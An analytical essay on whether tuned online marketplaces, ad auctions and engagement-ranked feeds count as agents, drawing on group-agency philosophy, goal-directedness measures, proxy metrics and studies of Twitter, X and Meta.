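The revenue scores are what one would expect. But the fixed auction also gets the highest possible score for the number of sales, although nobody chose its reserve to sell more items. It does so because 0.5 always sells more than the other available reserve, and it would lose its perfect score if 0 were also an option. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their measure depends heavily on which variables the modeller includes, and treat the score as a measure of evidence. They also warn that the score can change when the system meets new situations, and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues could help tell true goals from spurious ones.

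*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how fully a system uses its abilities. A score of 0 means it does no better than random choice, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow. When values run from 0 to 2, a reserve chosen at random from that range earns 0.667 on average and the best reserve earns 0.833. The fixed auction earns 0.75, halfway between, so it scores 0.5, while the tuned auction scores 1 once it has adjusted. But the fixed auction's score assumes that it could change its reserve and doesn't. If it can only use a reserve of 0.5, then random choice, actual performance and the best possible performance all earn 0.75, and the score is undefined (zero divided by zero).

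### When the answer depends on the model

Kenton and colleagues show that what their method classifies as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, a designer's blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. When the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is classified as a decision aimed at correct readings. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer is classified as the decision instead.

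The same thing happens with the piano. If the graph includes the dealer's choice, the reserve and the revenue, the choice is the decision. If it has no node for the dealer, whatever he would have done becomes part of the mechanism that sets the reserve. That mechanism responds to what buyers would pay, so the fixed reserve passes the test. The reserve failed earlier only because the dealer had already entered the number when the buyers changed. MacDermott and colleagues add that one can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

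Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any attempt to identify agents depends on the observer's decisions about where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. The tuning loop illustrates the difficulty with adapting, because two observers can describe it differently and both be right. Someone who watches only the reserve price sees it change whenever bidders do, while someone who reads the software sees a procedure that, much like a thermostat's, always gives the same answer to the same record of results.

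In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. One of their reasons is that agents respond to each other. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and calculating those moves quickly becomes too large a task to carry out.

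Tuned marketplaces have this problem whenever bidders know about the tuning. The lone bidder chose her bids based on how the seller set the reserve, so that every reserve from 0.25 to 0.5 earned the seller the same revenue, while the seller set the reserve based on her bids. Kenton and colleagues allow this kind of circular dependence between mechanisms but assume that it has a single solution. Here the outcome depends on which of the equally good reserves the seller picks, so the modeller has to specify that choice.

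Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is too strong for the simple auctions. People who draw different graphs can still run the experiment and agree on whether the reserve moves from 0.5 to 1 after values double. They may still disagree about whether to call the auction an agent, but the purpose of the question often settles which graph to use. An advertiser who wants to know whether bidding high this week will cost her more next week should leave the designers out of the graph and ask what the running system responds to. A historian who wants to know why a reserve stayed at 0.5 for ten years has to include the people who could have changed it.

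## Is the agent the marketplace, the algorithm or the company?

Drawing the boundary of a marketplace does not settle whether anything inside it is an agent, with aims and a view of its situation. The candidates are the software that adjusts the settings, the company that operates the marketplace, and the whole marketplace, including the people who trade there.

Pettit (2014), in *How to Tell if a Group is an Agent*, sets out conditions for agency that we can apply to the marketplace, the algorithm and the company. An agent has goals, represents its surroundings, and reliably pursues its goals according to those representations, even when circumstances inside or outside it change. This behaviour must also come from the system's own organisation. Pettit therefore excludes a system that a distant controller moves like a puppet, and one that takes every response from a pre-programmed table,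 even if they look clever from outside.

### Lookup tables and puppets

A fixed auction is much like a lookup table. If two people can each bid any whole number of dollars from 0 to 100, there are 101 × 101, or 10,201, possible pairs of bids, and somebody could print a booklet giving the winner and the price for each pair. Auction software calculates the answer instead of looking it up, but a clerk with the booklet would sell the same items to the same people at the same prices. Nothing in the booklet represents how well the auction is going, so a disappointing result can't change how the next pair of bids is handled.

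A tuned auction would need a far thicker booklet, because today's reserve depends on earlier auctions. To cover 1,000 auctions in a row, the booklet would need an entry for every possible history of bids, a number with more than 4,000 digits. Nobody could print it, but in principle it would set the same reserves as a real tuning loop, so behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is an agent. Pettit looks at how the system arrives at its response. A tuning loop stores a few averages, compares them and works out the next reserve, so it isn't a lookup table.

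The marketplace could still be a puppet, controlled by the company's staff. In Yahoo's 2008 experiment, staff decided when to apply the calculated reserve prices, so if they had taken a month off while advertisers' budgets doubled, the reserve prices would not have changed. The algorithm that Feng and colleagues designed would have kept adjusting.

Operators can hand over approval to software gradually. At first a manager might approve every change. Later the software adopts any change that raises revenue by at least 1 per cent, and the manager reads a monthly summary. Later still, the software also picks which changes to try. At each stage the marketplace can handle more without anyone stepping in, and Pettit's conditions don't specify exactly when it stops being a puppet.

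Some systems respond reliably to change but may still be too simple to count as agents. A sunflower turns to follow the sun, but Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, doesn't count it as an agent because changes in the sun's angle are too slight a challenge. His example of a simple agent is a robot that sets glasses, cups and bottles upright on a table. It has only one goal, but must notice which objects have fallen and adjust to their size, shape and distance. A loop that moves a single reserve price up or down is closer to the sunflower, while Amazon's Nessie, which the FTC says made a separate prediction for each product, was closer to the robot.

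Automating approval can make the software more like an agent without making the company any less of one. Pettit distinguishes two ways someone who speaks for a group can direct it. With hands-on control, she takes a direct part in deciding what the group does in each case. With arm's-length control, she lets standard routines make the adjustments, watches from the background and steps in if there is trouble. On the FTC's account, Amazon ran Nessie at arm's length, since the software chose the prices and people switched it off before Christmas.

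### The tuning software

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List describes an agent as having states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Even a simple system can have all three. Suppose a program repeatedly adjusts an auction's reserve price in the direction it estimates will raise revenue. Its estimate of the revenue curve's slope is a crude belief, the revenue metric is a crude desire, and changing the reserve price is the action.

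List argues that software above some threshold of autonomy is an agent distinct from the people who designed, own or operate it. He compares these people to parents, who shape a child but can't normally be held responsible for what she does as an adult. The comparison doesn't fit a loop with one setting well, because the operator supplies the metric and the step size and can replace either at any time. List accepts that some weaker systems are better seen as advanced tools, and such a loop is a good candidate.

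A program would have a better claim to being the agent if it controlled squashing, format prices and reserves together, predicted how advertisers would react to each, and invented a new mechanism when an old one stopped working. Saying that it was trying to raise revenue would then explain far more about its behavior than a list of its procedures would. At Google in 2018, people made those predictions and invented the mechanisms.

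### The operating company

List and Pettit hold that a well-organised company, court or state can be an agent over and above its members. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by crediting them with goals and beliefs. If we can't explain an organisation's behaviour without doing so, List argues, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has them, just as physicists' need for electromagnetic fields is a reason to think that the fields are real. Google turned to pricing launches when its revenue targets were at risk, and we can explain this much better by supposing that the company was pursuing a target than by citing the separate wishes of a few thousand engineers.

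A company still acts only through people, and List says in *Group agency and social ontology* that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. But a company's view can differ from the sum of its members' views. Suppose a company will raise a price only if revenue will rise and advertisers will stay, and three managers vote on each condition. One manager expects both, one expects only that revenue will rise, and one expects only that advertisers will stay. Each condition passes two to one, so the company raises the price, even though two of the three managers think its policy rules the increase out.

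| Manager | Will revenue rise? | Will advertisers stay? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the managers think revenue will rise, most think advertisers will stay, and most oppose the launch. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. To act consistently, the managers have to overrule one of their own majorities, for instance by launching even though two of the three think it a mistake. The company's position then doesn't simply follow from its members' views, which is why Pettit says that such a group has a mind of its own. An operator that judged every launch by a single metric would avoid the contradiction, because it would always choose the version with the higher score. Google's staff didn't rely on a single metric, since they sometimes gave up revenue to slow the rise in prices.

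Moen objects that List and Pettit overlook how strategically members can behave, and he doubts that treating groups as agents helps us predict them. Suppose the three managers agree to let the first two questions decide, and sincere votes would approve the launch. Ana opposes the launch and foresees this result, so she votes that revenue won't rise. The company rejects the launch, and its official view is now that revenue wouldn't have risen, although two of the three managers think it would have. Anyone relying on that view would predict the company's next decision badly and would do better to study Ana.

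Teams with revenue targets have similar reasons to slant what they report, so the objection has some force against any company that tunes a marketplace. But Ana's trick works only because the others accept the result of the vote. Pettit calls this acquiescence, and he thinks every human group agent needs it. Members knowingly play the part the group requires of them and accept that others will play theirs. They needn't do so gladly. A worker who takes a job to avoid starvation still takes part knowingly.

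Outsiders can also engage with a company, which they cannot do with a price. Pettit holds that we recognise group agents by being able to engage with them. When customers and politicians criticised the price tests on Instacart, the company responded and ended the tests.

Engagement includes promises. A person who fails to do what she said she intended can claim that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. According to Pettit, a group can't use the first excuse, because what its authorised voice declares is what the group intends. If the group promises, it gives up the second excuse too. Because others can hold a company to its words, it has reason to choose them carefully, as Google did when it made its explanation of ad prices vaguer. Some auction designs also depend on a promise. The scheme in which a single bid above 3 permanently raises the reserve works only if bidders trust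 the seller to follow the announced rule.

### The whole marketplace

Newspapers sometimes report that the bond market wants a government to borrow less. When investors fear a government may not repay its debts, they sell its bonds, the price falls, and new borrowing costs more, which can force a change of policy. Pettit sees no agent here, only a network of traders. Each sells because she expects to lose money by keeping the bonds, and even a trader who would like the government to borrow more may sell.

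Google's auction looks much the same once the boundary includes the advertisers. The company wanted higher prices, but advertisers wanted cheap customers and cut back enough to cancel about half of the initial revenue gain. These opposed goals easily explain the loss, which can't be explained by treating the whole marketplace as having the single goal of raising revenue.

A group can be an agent even when its members are in conflict, and List accepts that they may be locked in deep power struggles. Google's head of search, for example, complained that his staff were becoming too involved with ads. Google's managers could settle that dispute, but no one at Google can instruct a florist to bid more for ads.

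A group whose members can each refuse a change also passes up gains that a single agent would take. Suppose an operator offers two changes to its rules. One would earn florist A $30 a week and cost florist B $10, and the other would do the reverse. If both florists must agree to each change, B refuses the first and A refuses the second, although the two together would leave each florist $20 a week better off. A single owner of both shops would accept each change.

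A defender of the wider boundary can reply that sensible florists would agree to accept both changes or compensate each other. Two florists who trust each other might, but thousands of advertisers who can't see one another's bids have no practical way to do so. If they managed it, they would form a group agent, which would probably aim at lower prices and so oppose the operator.

Markets can seem most like agents when somebody tries to block them. If the town with the new hospital caps rents, landlords may demand larger deposits, let flats to friends or charge extra for an old sofa. When the town bans one of these practices, another spreads. Each landlord is getting round the cap for her own reasons, and those separate efforts explain the whole result, so we don't need to suppose that the market is trying to get round it too.

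Functional accounts offer a more careful argument. Without trying to settle what a mind is, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, argue from studies of groups that a group can have particular capacities, such as memory and problem solving, as an individual does. On this approach, a marketplace that finds a suitable advertisement for each of billions of searches is solving a problem that no participant solves. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* examines such arguments. The question in its title is the right one to ask, because a group can do something that no member could do alone, such as carry a piano, without being an agent in addition to its members.

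Thicke (2017), in *Market Epistemology*, argues that markets have beliefs, which prices indicate and which are more than the average of what traders believe. If he is right, a marketplace might meet the first of List's three requirements, but that alone would not give it a goal. Thicke thinks a market's belief is justified only under certain conditions, including that nobody manipulates prices. Tuning can break that condition. Squashing, for instance, raised the winning florist's price although neither the bids nor the searchers' behaviour had changed. The more an operator adjusts prices for its own ends, the less those prices indicate what the participants collectively think.

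Another approach treats the market as part of its participants' thinking. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does work we would call thinking had it happened inside, as pencil and paper do when somebody works out a sum. *Economic Reasoning and Interaction in Socially Extended Market Institutions* (Gallagher, Mastrogiorgio and Petracca, 2019) extends this idea to markets. A shopper who compares prices and watches what others buy is using the market to help work out what a thing is worth. This makes the market part of many people's minds without giving it a mind of its own. Johnson, Schotanus and Kelso (2024) describe a bolder research programme, the Market Mind Hypothesis, which treats minds and markets as one continuous complex system. That system includes the operator, the florists and the searchers, so the hypothesis can't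 help show whose aim a price increase serves.

Huebner (2013), in *Macrocognition*, sets a stricter condition. He attributes a mind to a group when its specialised parts fit together to produce goal-directed behaviour by the group, and he expects some such minds to be more like a honeybee's or a cat's than a person's. In a tuned marketplace, one program predicts clicks, another calculates prices, staff design experiments and managers approve launches. These specialised parts all belong to the operator. A florist who advertises there hasn't been fitted to the other parts, and she can take her budget and her goals to another site. Huebner's condition therefore supports a boundary around the company and its software together. List's view supports the same boundary. He suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics, and that new technology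 may blur the line between the two.

Pettit's reason for leaving the advertisers out is more open to question. He allows that ants and bees, which follow more or less mechanical programmes, can form a single agent without knowing it. He assumes that people can't, because we think of each person as answerable for what she does. Some advertisers mistook Google's price increases for ordinary fluctuation and so served the company's aim unknowingly, which on Pettit's account keeps them outside the group. One can fairly ask why knowledge should matter for people if it doesn't for bees. But the advertisers also differ from bees in another way, since they lowered their bids when clicks became more expensive, while the bees' behaviour keeps the hive going.

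### When the operator also bids

When an advertiser lets the operator's own software bid for her, it becomes much harder to separate the two sides. Suppose a florist can buy 100 clicks a day at $1 each and another 100 at $2 each, and one click in 20 leads to a sale. The software buys all 200 clicks for $300, and she makes 10 sales at an advertising cost of $30 each. If the operator then raises both prices by 10 per cent, the result depends on the instruction she has given the software.

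| Florist's instruction | Clicks after the increase | Sales | Operator's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at most $30 per sale on average | 157 | 7.9 | $236 |
| Get as many sales as possible for $300 | 186 | 9.3 | $300 |

If the florist tells the software to pay at most $30 per sale, it buys the cheaper clicks first and then as many of the more expensive ones as the limit allows. Once she reaches the limit, the operator's revenue is $30 times the number of sales, so an increase in click prices reduces both her sales and the operator's revenue. If she instead tells the software to spend $300, the operator loses nothing and she bears the whole cost of the increase.

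The bidding software seems to serve the florist, since she picks its instruction. On Clark's view it might even be part of her thinking, like the pencil and paper she uses to do a sum. But the operator wrote the software, decides how it predicts sales and can change it overnight. The operator also runs both the program that raises prices and the one that works against the increase. Of the three things List requires of an agent, the florist has the goal, while the operator's software holds the representations and takes the action.

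One way to find out whom the software works for is to change one side's aim and see whether the bids change. If the florist lowers her limit to $25 and the bids fall, the software is working for her. If the bids move when the operator's aims change but her instructions don't, it is working for the operator too. This can be hard to judge from outside. Google's Poirot project lowered large advertisers' bids on rival exchanges, which moved their spending to Google's exchange but may also have saved them money, so the shift in spending alone doesn't show whose interest the software was serving.

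The operator also has information that a seller in an ordinary sealed-bid auction lacks. If it knows the florist's limit is $30, it could raise her prices until she was only just within that limit, without needing the fake bids that worried Vickrey. If she suspected this, she could protect herself by shading her bid again, this time by giving a limit lower than her real one to the software that bids for her.

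## Does a tuned marketplace pursue its metric or what its owner wants?

A florist wants a profitable shop, but her bidding software can't optimize for that directly, so she tells it to pay at most $30 per sale, a limit that usually goes with profit. Similarly, the company that owns a marketplace wants profit for years to come but can't wait years to decide on a new ranking rule, so it judges the rule by clicks, bookings or a week's revenue.

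*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. The companies care most about results that take longer to appear, such as whether people still use the service in six months. So they measure a short-run substitute, called a proxy metric, and estimate the long-run results.

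### Goodhart's law

A metric that stands in for the owner's aim may track it closely until someone starts tuning the marketplace to raise the metric, a problem known as Goodhart's law. One workshop participant gave an example from online platforms. In past experiments, changes that made people more active after 7 days also tended to make them more active after 60, so 7-day activity looks like a good sign of lasting interest. A team that has to raise this number can send everyone a notification every seven days. Many people will open the app, but their visits will no longer be a good sign of lasting interest.

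A metric can also mislead when the damage comes slowly. Suppose a shopping site puts more sponsored products in its search results. Revenue per user rises by 4 per cent at once, but the number of users, which would otherwise have held steady, falls by 0.2 per cent each month because of the clutter.

| Months after the change | Users | Revenue per user | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
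| 0 | 100 | 104 | 104 |
| 12 | 97.6 | 104 | 101.5 |
| 20 | 96.1 | 104 | 99.9 |
| 36 | 93.0 | 104 | 96.8 |
| 60 | 88.7 | 104 | 92.2 |

Total revenue falls below its old level after about 20 months, and a little over three years after the change the site has lost all the extra money it made. A two-week test would show a gain of about 3.9 per cent and one extra user in a thousand leaving. If 2.5 per cent of users leave every two weeks anyway, a test with 100,000 users in each group would fail to detect that extra loss about seven times in ten.

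Testing again later doesn't help. In month 36 the site could bring back the old results for half of its remaining users, and revenue from them would fall by nearly 4 per cent. The test would leave out the people who had already left. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same weakness in real experiments, which include too many very active users and can miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test. To see the loss, the site would need a holdout, a group of users kept on the old version from the start.

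### People who learn to ignore ads

Google found a loss of this kind in its own search advertising more than a decade ago. Showing more ads on a page brings more clicks at first, but users gradually learn to ignore ads. To separate the two effects, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, showed one group of users a changed version of the ads for several months and left another group on the old version. Then they showed both groups identical ads. Any difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from habits they had formed earlier.

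This takes months to give an answer, so they added a group that saw the changed ads for just one day. Each day, software picked new members for it from a large pool of people who normally saw the old version. Both groups saw the same ads on any given day, but only the long-term group had had time to learn from them. If the one-day group clicked on 10 ads in every 1,000 and the long-term group on 9, learning had cut clicking by a tenth.

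Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes in this way, and each time people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. Their willingness depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on, which Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. In 2011 Google changed its ranking to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, which is the cost that its auction score subtracts. Google also halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, which the researchers say was good for users and for the business.

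All three worked at Google and were describing their own successes. They also had very few studies to learn from, since each took about three months, which may still be too short. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, where changing the number of ads could have more than twice the effect after a year that it had after two months.

### Better substitutes

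The simplest substitute is the short-run version of the number the company cares about, such as daily visitors this week instead of next spring. The workshop participants agreed that this is often hard to beat. Netflix researchers looked back at 200 A/B tests and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of them. Microsoft found no test in which a statistically significant gain later became a significant loss, or the reverse. These results are reassuring about most changes, but two months is well short of the 20 months in the invented example.

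Reversals do happen, mostly in changes to the quality of content, in pricing, and in games that squeeze their players for money. Sigerson and colleagues collected several:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped sending less relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Viewing time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Viewing time was higher after three months |
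| Facebook removed some quality checks from one group's ranking | Posts seen rose about 0.4% after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| Bing deliberately made search results worse | People searched again to finish the same task | People came back less often |

A tuning loop scored on the early result would have made the wrong choice in all four cases. In the Bing experiment, people made extra searches because their first ones had failed, so an operator counting searches could mistake the failure for popularity.

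Companies can also combine several short-run measurements into a prediction of the long-run result, called a surrogate index. They may build it from past experiments or from ordinary user records. Ordinary records are plentiful but misleading, because people with a lot of free time are active both this week and six months later, whatever the company does. In the Pandora study, predictions from such records sometimes got even the direction of the long-run effect wrong.

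Past experiments avoid that problem but have another. If a company splits its users at random and changes nothing, one group will by chance contain more enthusiasts, who click more this week and visit more next spring. Across hundreds of small experiments, these chance differences make clicks seem to cause later visits even if no experiment had any effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two halves and compare clicks in one half with later visits in the other. The halves share the true effect of the change but not the chance differences. Companies also tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, so they have fewer long-run results for harmful changes than for good ones.

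*PROXIMA* (2026) proposes checking a substitute metric against past tests. The metric's effects should rise and fall with the long-term effects, and it should usually lead to the same decision. Both conditions should hold for each group of users separately, because a metric could work well for established users and badly for new ones. Sigerson and colleagues note, from earlier work that includes Chou (2026), *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, that a large test can use a metric that is closer to the long-run aim but harder to move. According to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), testing on users simulated by a language model makes the problem of relying on a substitute worse, because the simulated click stands in for a human click, which itself stands in for the long-run result.

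### Ranking by engagement

Social media feeds rely heavily on substitute metrics. The operator sells advertisers a share of readers' attention. To decide what each reader sees, software predicts her engagement with each post, meaning how she will respond to it. In April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying, watching a video and staying on a post for at least two minutes.

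A ranking rule can multiply the predicted chance of each user action by a weight and add up the results. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, the weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 5 for a two-minute view.

| Post | Likes per 100 readers | Replies | Two-minute views | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | 10 | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 4 | 5 | 6 | 84 |

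The insult ranks first, although fewer people like it, and an angry reply counts the same as a grateful one. The operator can tune the weights by testing which ones keep people on the site longest.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

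The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the latest ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Ranked tweets compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
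| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that its ranking kept people on the site longer than showing the latest tweets did. But readers said they preferred the ranked tweets only slightly overall, and for politics they preferred the latest ones. The metric therefore conflicted with readers' stated preferences mainly on politics, where anger was by far the emotion that the ranking amplified most.

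Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new list was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Feeds based on stated wishes could therefore shelter people from disagreement. However, the re-ranking had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already chosen for engagement, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

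Recent studies have also found that the feeds people ask for differ from those engagement ranking would give them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds to suit themselves, and the results were further from the engagement-maximising feed than a random order was. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people compared a baseline feed with one built from an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview feed 48 per cent of the time and the baseline 29 per cent. These studies record what people say they like, and neither shows that they would keep using such a feed for a year.

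### When more use means less benefit

The gap between engagement and satisfaction need not come from greed. It could also arise on a platform that cared only about its users' welfare, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps and refills it, while she is hoping he'll take the bowl away. Refilling it would have been right if the bowl had held salad.

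In their model a user has a thoughtful side, which decides whether to visit and knows what is worth her time, and an impulsive side, which sometimes carries on to the next item before the thoughtful side can object. Four numbers describe her visit. An item is worth v to her on average while she still wants more, and the time it takes is worth W to her elsewhere. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. With probability p, an item sets off the impulsive side and she goes on to the next one regardless. The researchers call p "moreishness". On average,

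items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she viewed after she wanted to stop. If her expected benefit is negative, she doesn't visit. When v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, she wants ten items, and the platform can change only how moreish they are.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
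|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

A tuning loop scored on items viewed would keep every increase until one made her quit without warning. It would then return to 0.83, the setting at which she views the most and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging setting leaves her with no benefit even when moreish items are also somewhat more valuable to her. In that case, engagement and benefit can rise together at first, but benefit then falls while engagement keeps rising.

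The number of items viewed isn't enough to determine which situation the platform is in. If the platform improved its content so that she wanted 13 items instead of 10, with no moreishness, she would also view 13 items, but her benefit would be 6.5 instead of 2. Distinguishing the two cases requires other evidence, such as surveys or whether she chooses to come back.

The model assumes that she can judge fairly well whether a visit is worthwhile. Addiction may weaken that judgement, and the model leaves out how past use can change what she wants later. With millions of users who quit at different points, the sudden exit would also become a slow loss, much like the one at the invented shopping site.

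### Changing people as well as predicting them

A feed can raise engagement by finding what people already like or by changing what they like. A navigation app shows the difference on a small scale. If it predicts a jam on one road, drivers avoid the road, so the prediction changes the traffic. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose measuring how far a company can change its participants in this way. For each change f that the company could make, compare every participant's present behaviour, z(u), with their behaviour after the change, z_f(u), and average the differences. Performative power is the largest such average:

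P = max over f of the average over u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

If a video site could make one change that shifted each person's weekly viewing of cooking videos by 3 minutes and another that shifted it by 10, its performative power over cooking videos would be 10 minutes, the larger of the two shifts. Calculating this requires deciding who counts as a participant, which behaviour to measure and which changes to consider, but not knowing what the company wants.

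A company with little performative power does best to learn from people as they are. Hardt and colleagues compare it to a firm in a competitive market that has to accept the going price. A company with a lot of performative power can gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. An A/B test measures the combined result of learning and steering, so a tuning loop can steer people without anyone planning to. But the loop favours only steering whose effects show up before the test ends. Google's 2011 ranking change allowed for steering that hurt the company, since people had been learning from its ads not to look at them.

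Competition reduces this power. In one of the paper's models, two firms offering equally good services end up with none, because users would leave whichever firm asked more of them. In practice, though, platforms do have some power. Using an earlier study of search ads, Hardt and colleagues calculated that moving an ad from second place to first raised clicks by at least 21 per cent. In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt later designed an experiment to measure how far a search engine can redirect web traffic by rearranging its results.

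Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give evidence that a ranked feed's steering of users can persist after the feed is turned off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one became more engaged, and their answers on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They were also more likely to follow a conservative account (11.7 per cent against 8.0 per cent).

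Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to people continuing to follow accounts they had found through the ranking. They found no significant change in party loyalty or in hostility between parties. The experiment doesn't show that anyone at X intended the shift, since tuning the feed for engagement could produce it without any political aim. But it does show that dropping a metric may not undo the effects of tuning to it.

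### Two readings of the goal

On one reading, a tuned marketplace pursues its metric. The test that Kenton and colleagues proposed supports this, because the tuning loop's settings change when the metric changes but not when only the owner's wishes change.

On the other reading, the marketplace pursues its owner's goal and the metric is a means to it, because the owner replaces a metric that doesn't serve that goal. The same test supports this reading if it also covers the process that chooses the metric. If Google had learned that users tired of ads clicked just as often, it would have had no reason to change its ranking in 2011.

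Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, testified that time spent was a major goal until some time in 2017 and that the company has mostly used other metrics since (Lee, 2026, *'That's not what we're trying to do'*). This fits the view that a tuned marketplace pursues what its owner wants. But a lawyer at a Los Angeles trial showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 by 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. Zuckerberg described time spent as a proxy for whether people find the service valuable.

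Zuckerberg described his basic assumption as "if something is valuable, people will do it more" (California Insider, *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*). Kleinberg and colleagues would accept that, but their model shows that people may also do more of something that has become less valuable to them, so increased use doesn't prove increased value. Meta is appealing the Los Angeles jury's verdict against it (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026), and in August it reached a $17 billion settlement with US states (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

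Even strong evidence that users are unhappy can't show whether a tuned marketplace pursues its metric or what its owner wants. If longer visits sell more advertising, the metric and the owner's profit rise together, and only the users lose. The Twitter experiment found a gap between the ranking and readers' wishes, which is compatible with either reading. To tell the two apart, we need to see what the owner does when the metric goes up but the owner loses.

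Facebook's removal of quality checks for one group of users comes close. After a month that group was more active than users who still had the checks, but Facebook kept the checks for everyone else. After two years the group was less active. A company that followed only its short-run numbers would have removed the checks for everyone. Google's practice of counting only half of the measured gain from a price increase also suggests that companies look beyond those numbers, as does the workshop's conclusion that experiments are one of several things managers consider before a launch.

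The view that a tuned marketplace pursues its metric would gain support if a company had good evidence that the metric was costing it money and still tuned to it for years, perhaps because staff earned bonuses for raising it. Instagram's milestones don't show this, because nothing suggests that the extra minutes cost Meta money. Companies that never check whether their metric costs them money are more common, but they are a less clear case. Sigerson and colleagues could confirm only that at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer, and many companies have too few long tests to learn good substitute metrics from them. Between such checks, the settings follow the metric even if the owner would prefer otherwise.

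Which reading is better therefore depends on how far ahead one wants to predict. Knowing the metric is enough to predict what the invented shopping site's search page will look like next month, but predicting it five years ahead would also require knowing whether the site kept a holdout and whether its managers would act on the results.

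## Whose goal is it, and who can change it?

If the managers of a shopping site learn that clutter is driving users away, they can have their staff tune the site to another metric. This power to replace the objective is one reason to say that the original goal was theirs. We can also ask who chose the objective, who benefits from it, and who answers for the harm it does.

The two questions can have different answers. By Instacart's account, supermarkets chose to run the price tests on its platform, and both they and Instacart stood to gain. But only Instacart could end the tests for every retailer at once, and it had to answer the complaints.

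### Goals of its own and goals from others

A guide dog leads its owner around a hole in the pavement. The trainer taught it to do this so that blind people could walk safely, and the owner relies on it to get to the shops, but the dog may only want a biscuit. Wanting the biscuit is the dog's own goal, while its job comes from the people who trained it and use it. If those people all disappeared, the dog would still want food, but a white cane would have no goal, because its only purpose was the one people gave it.

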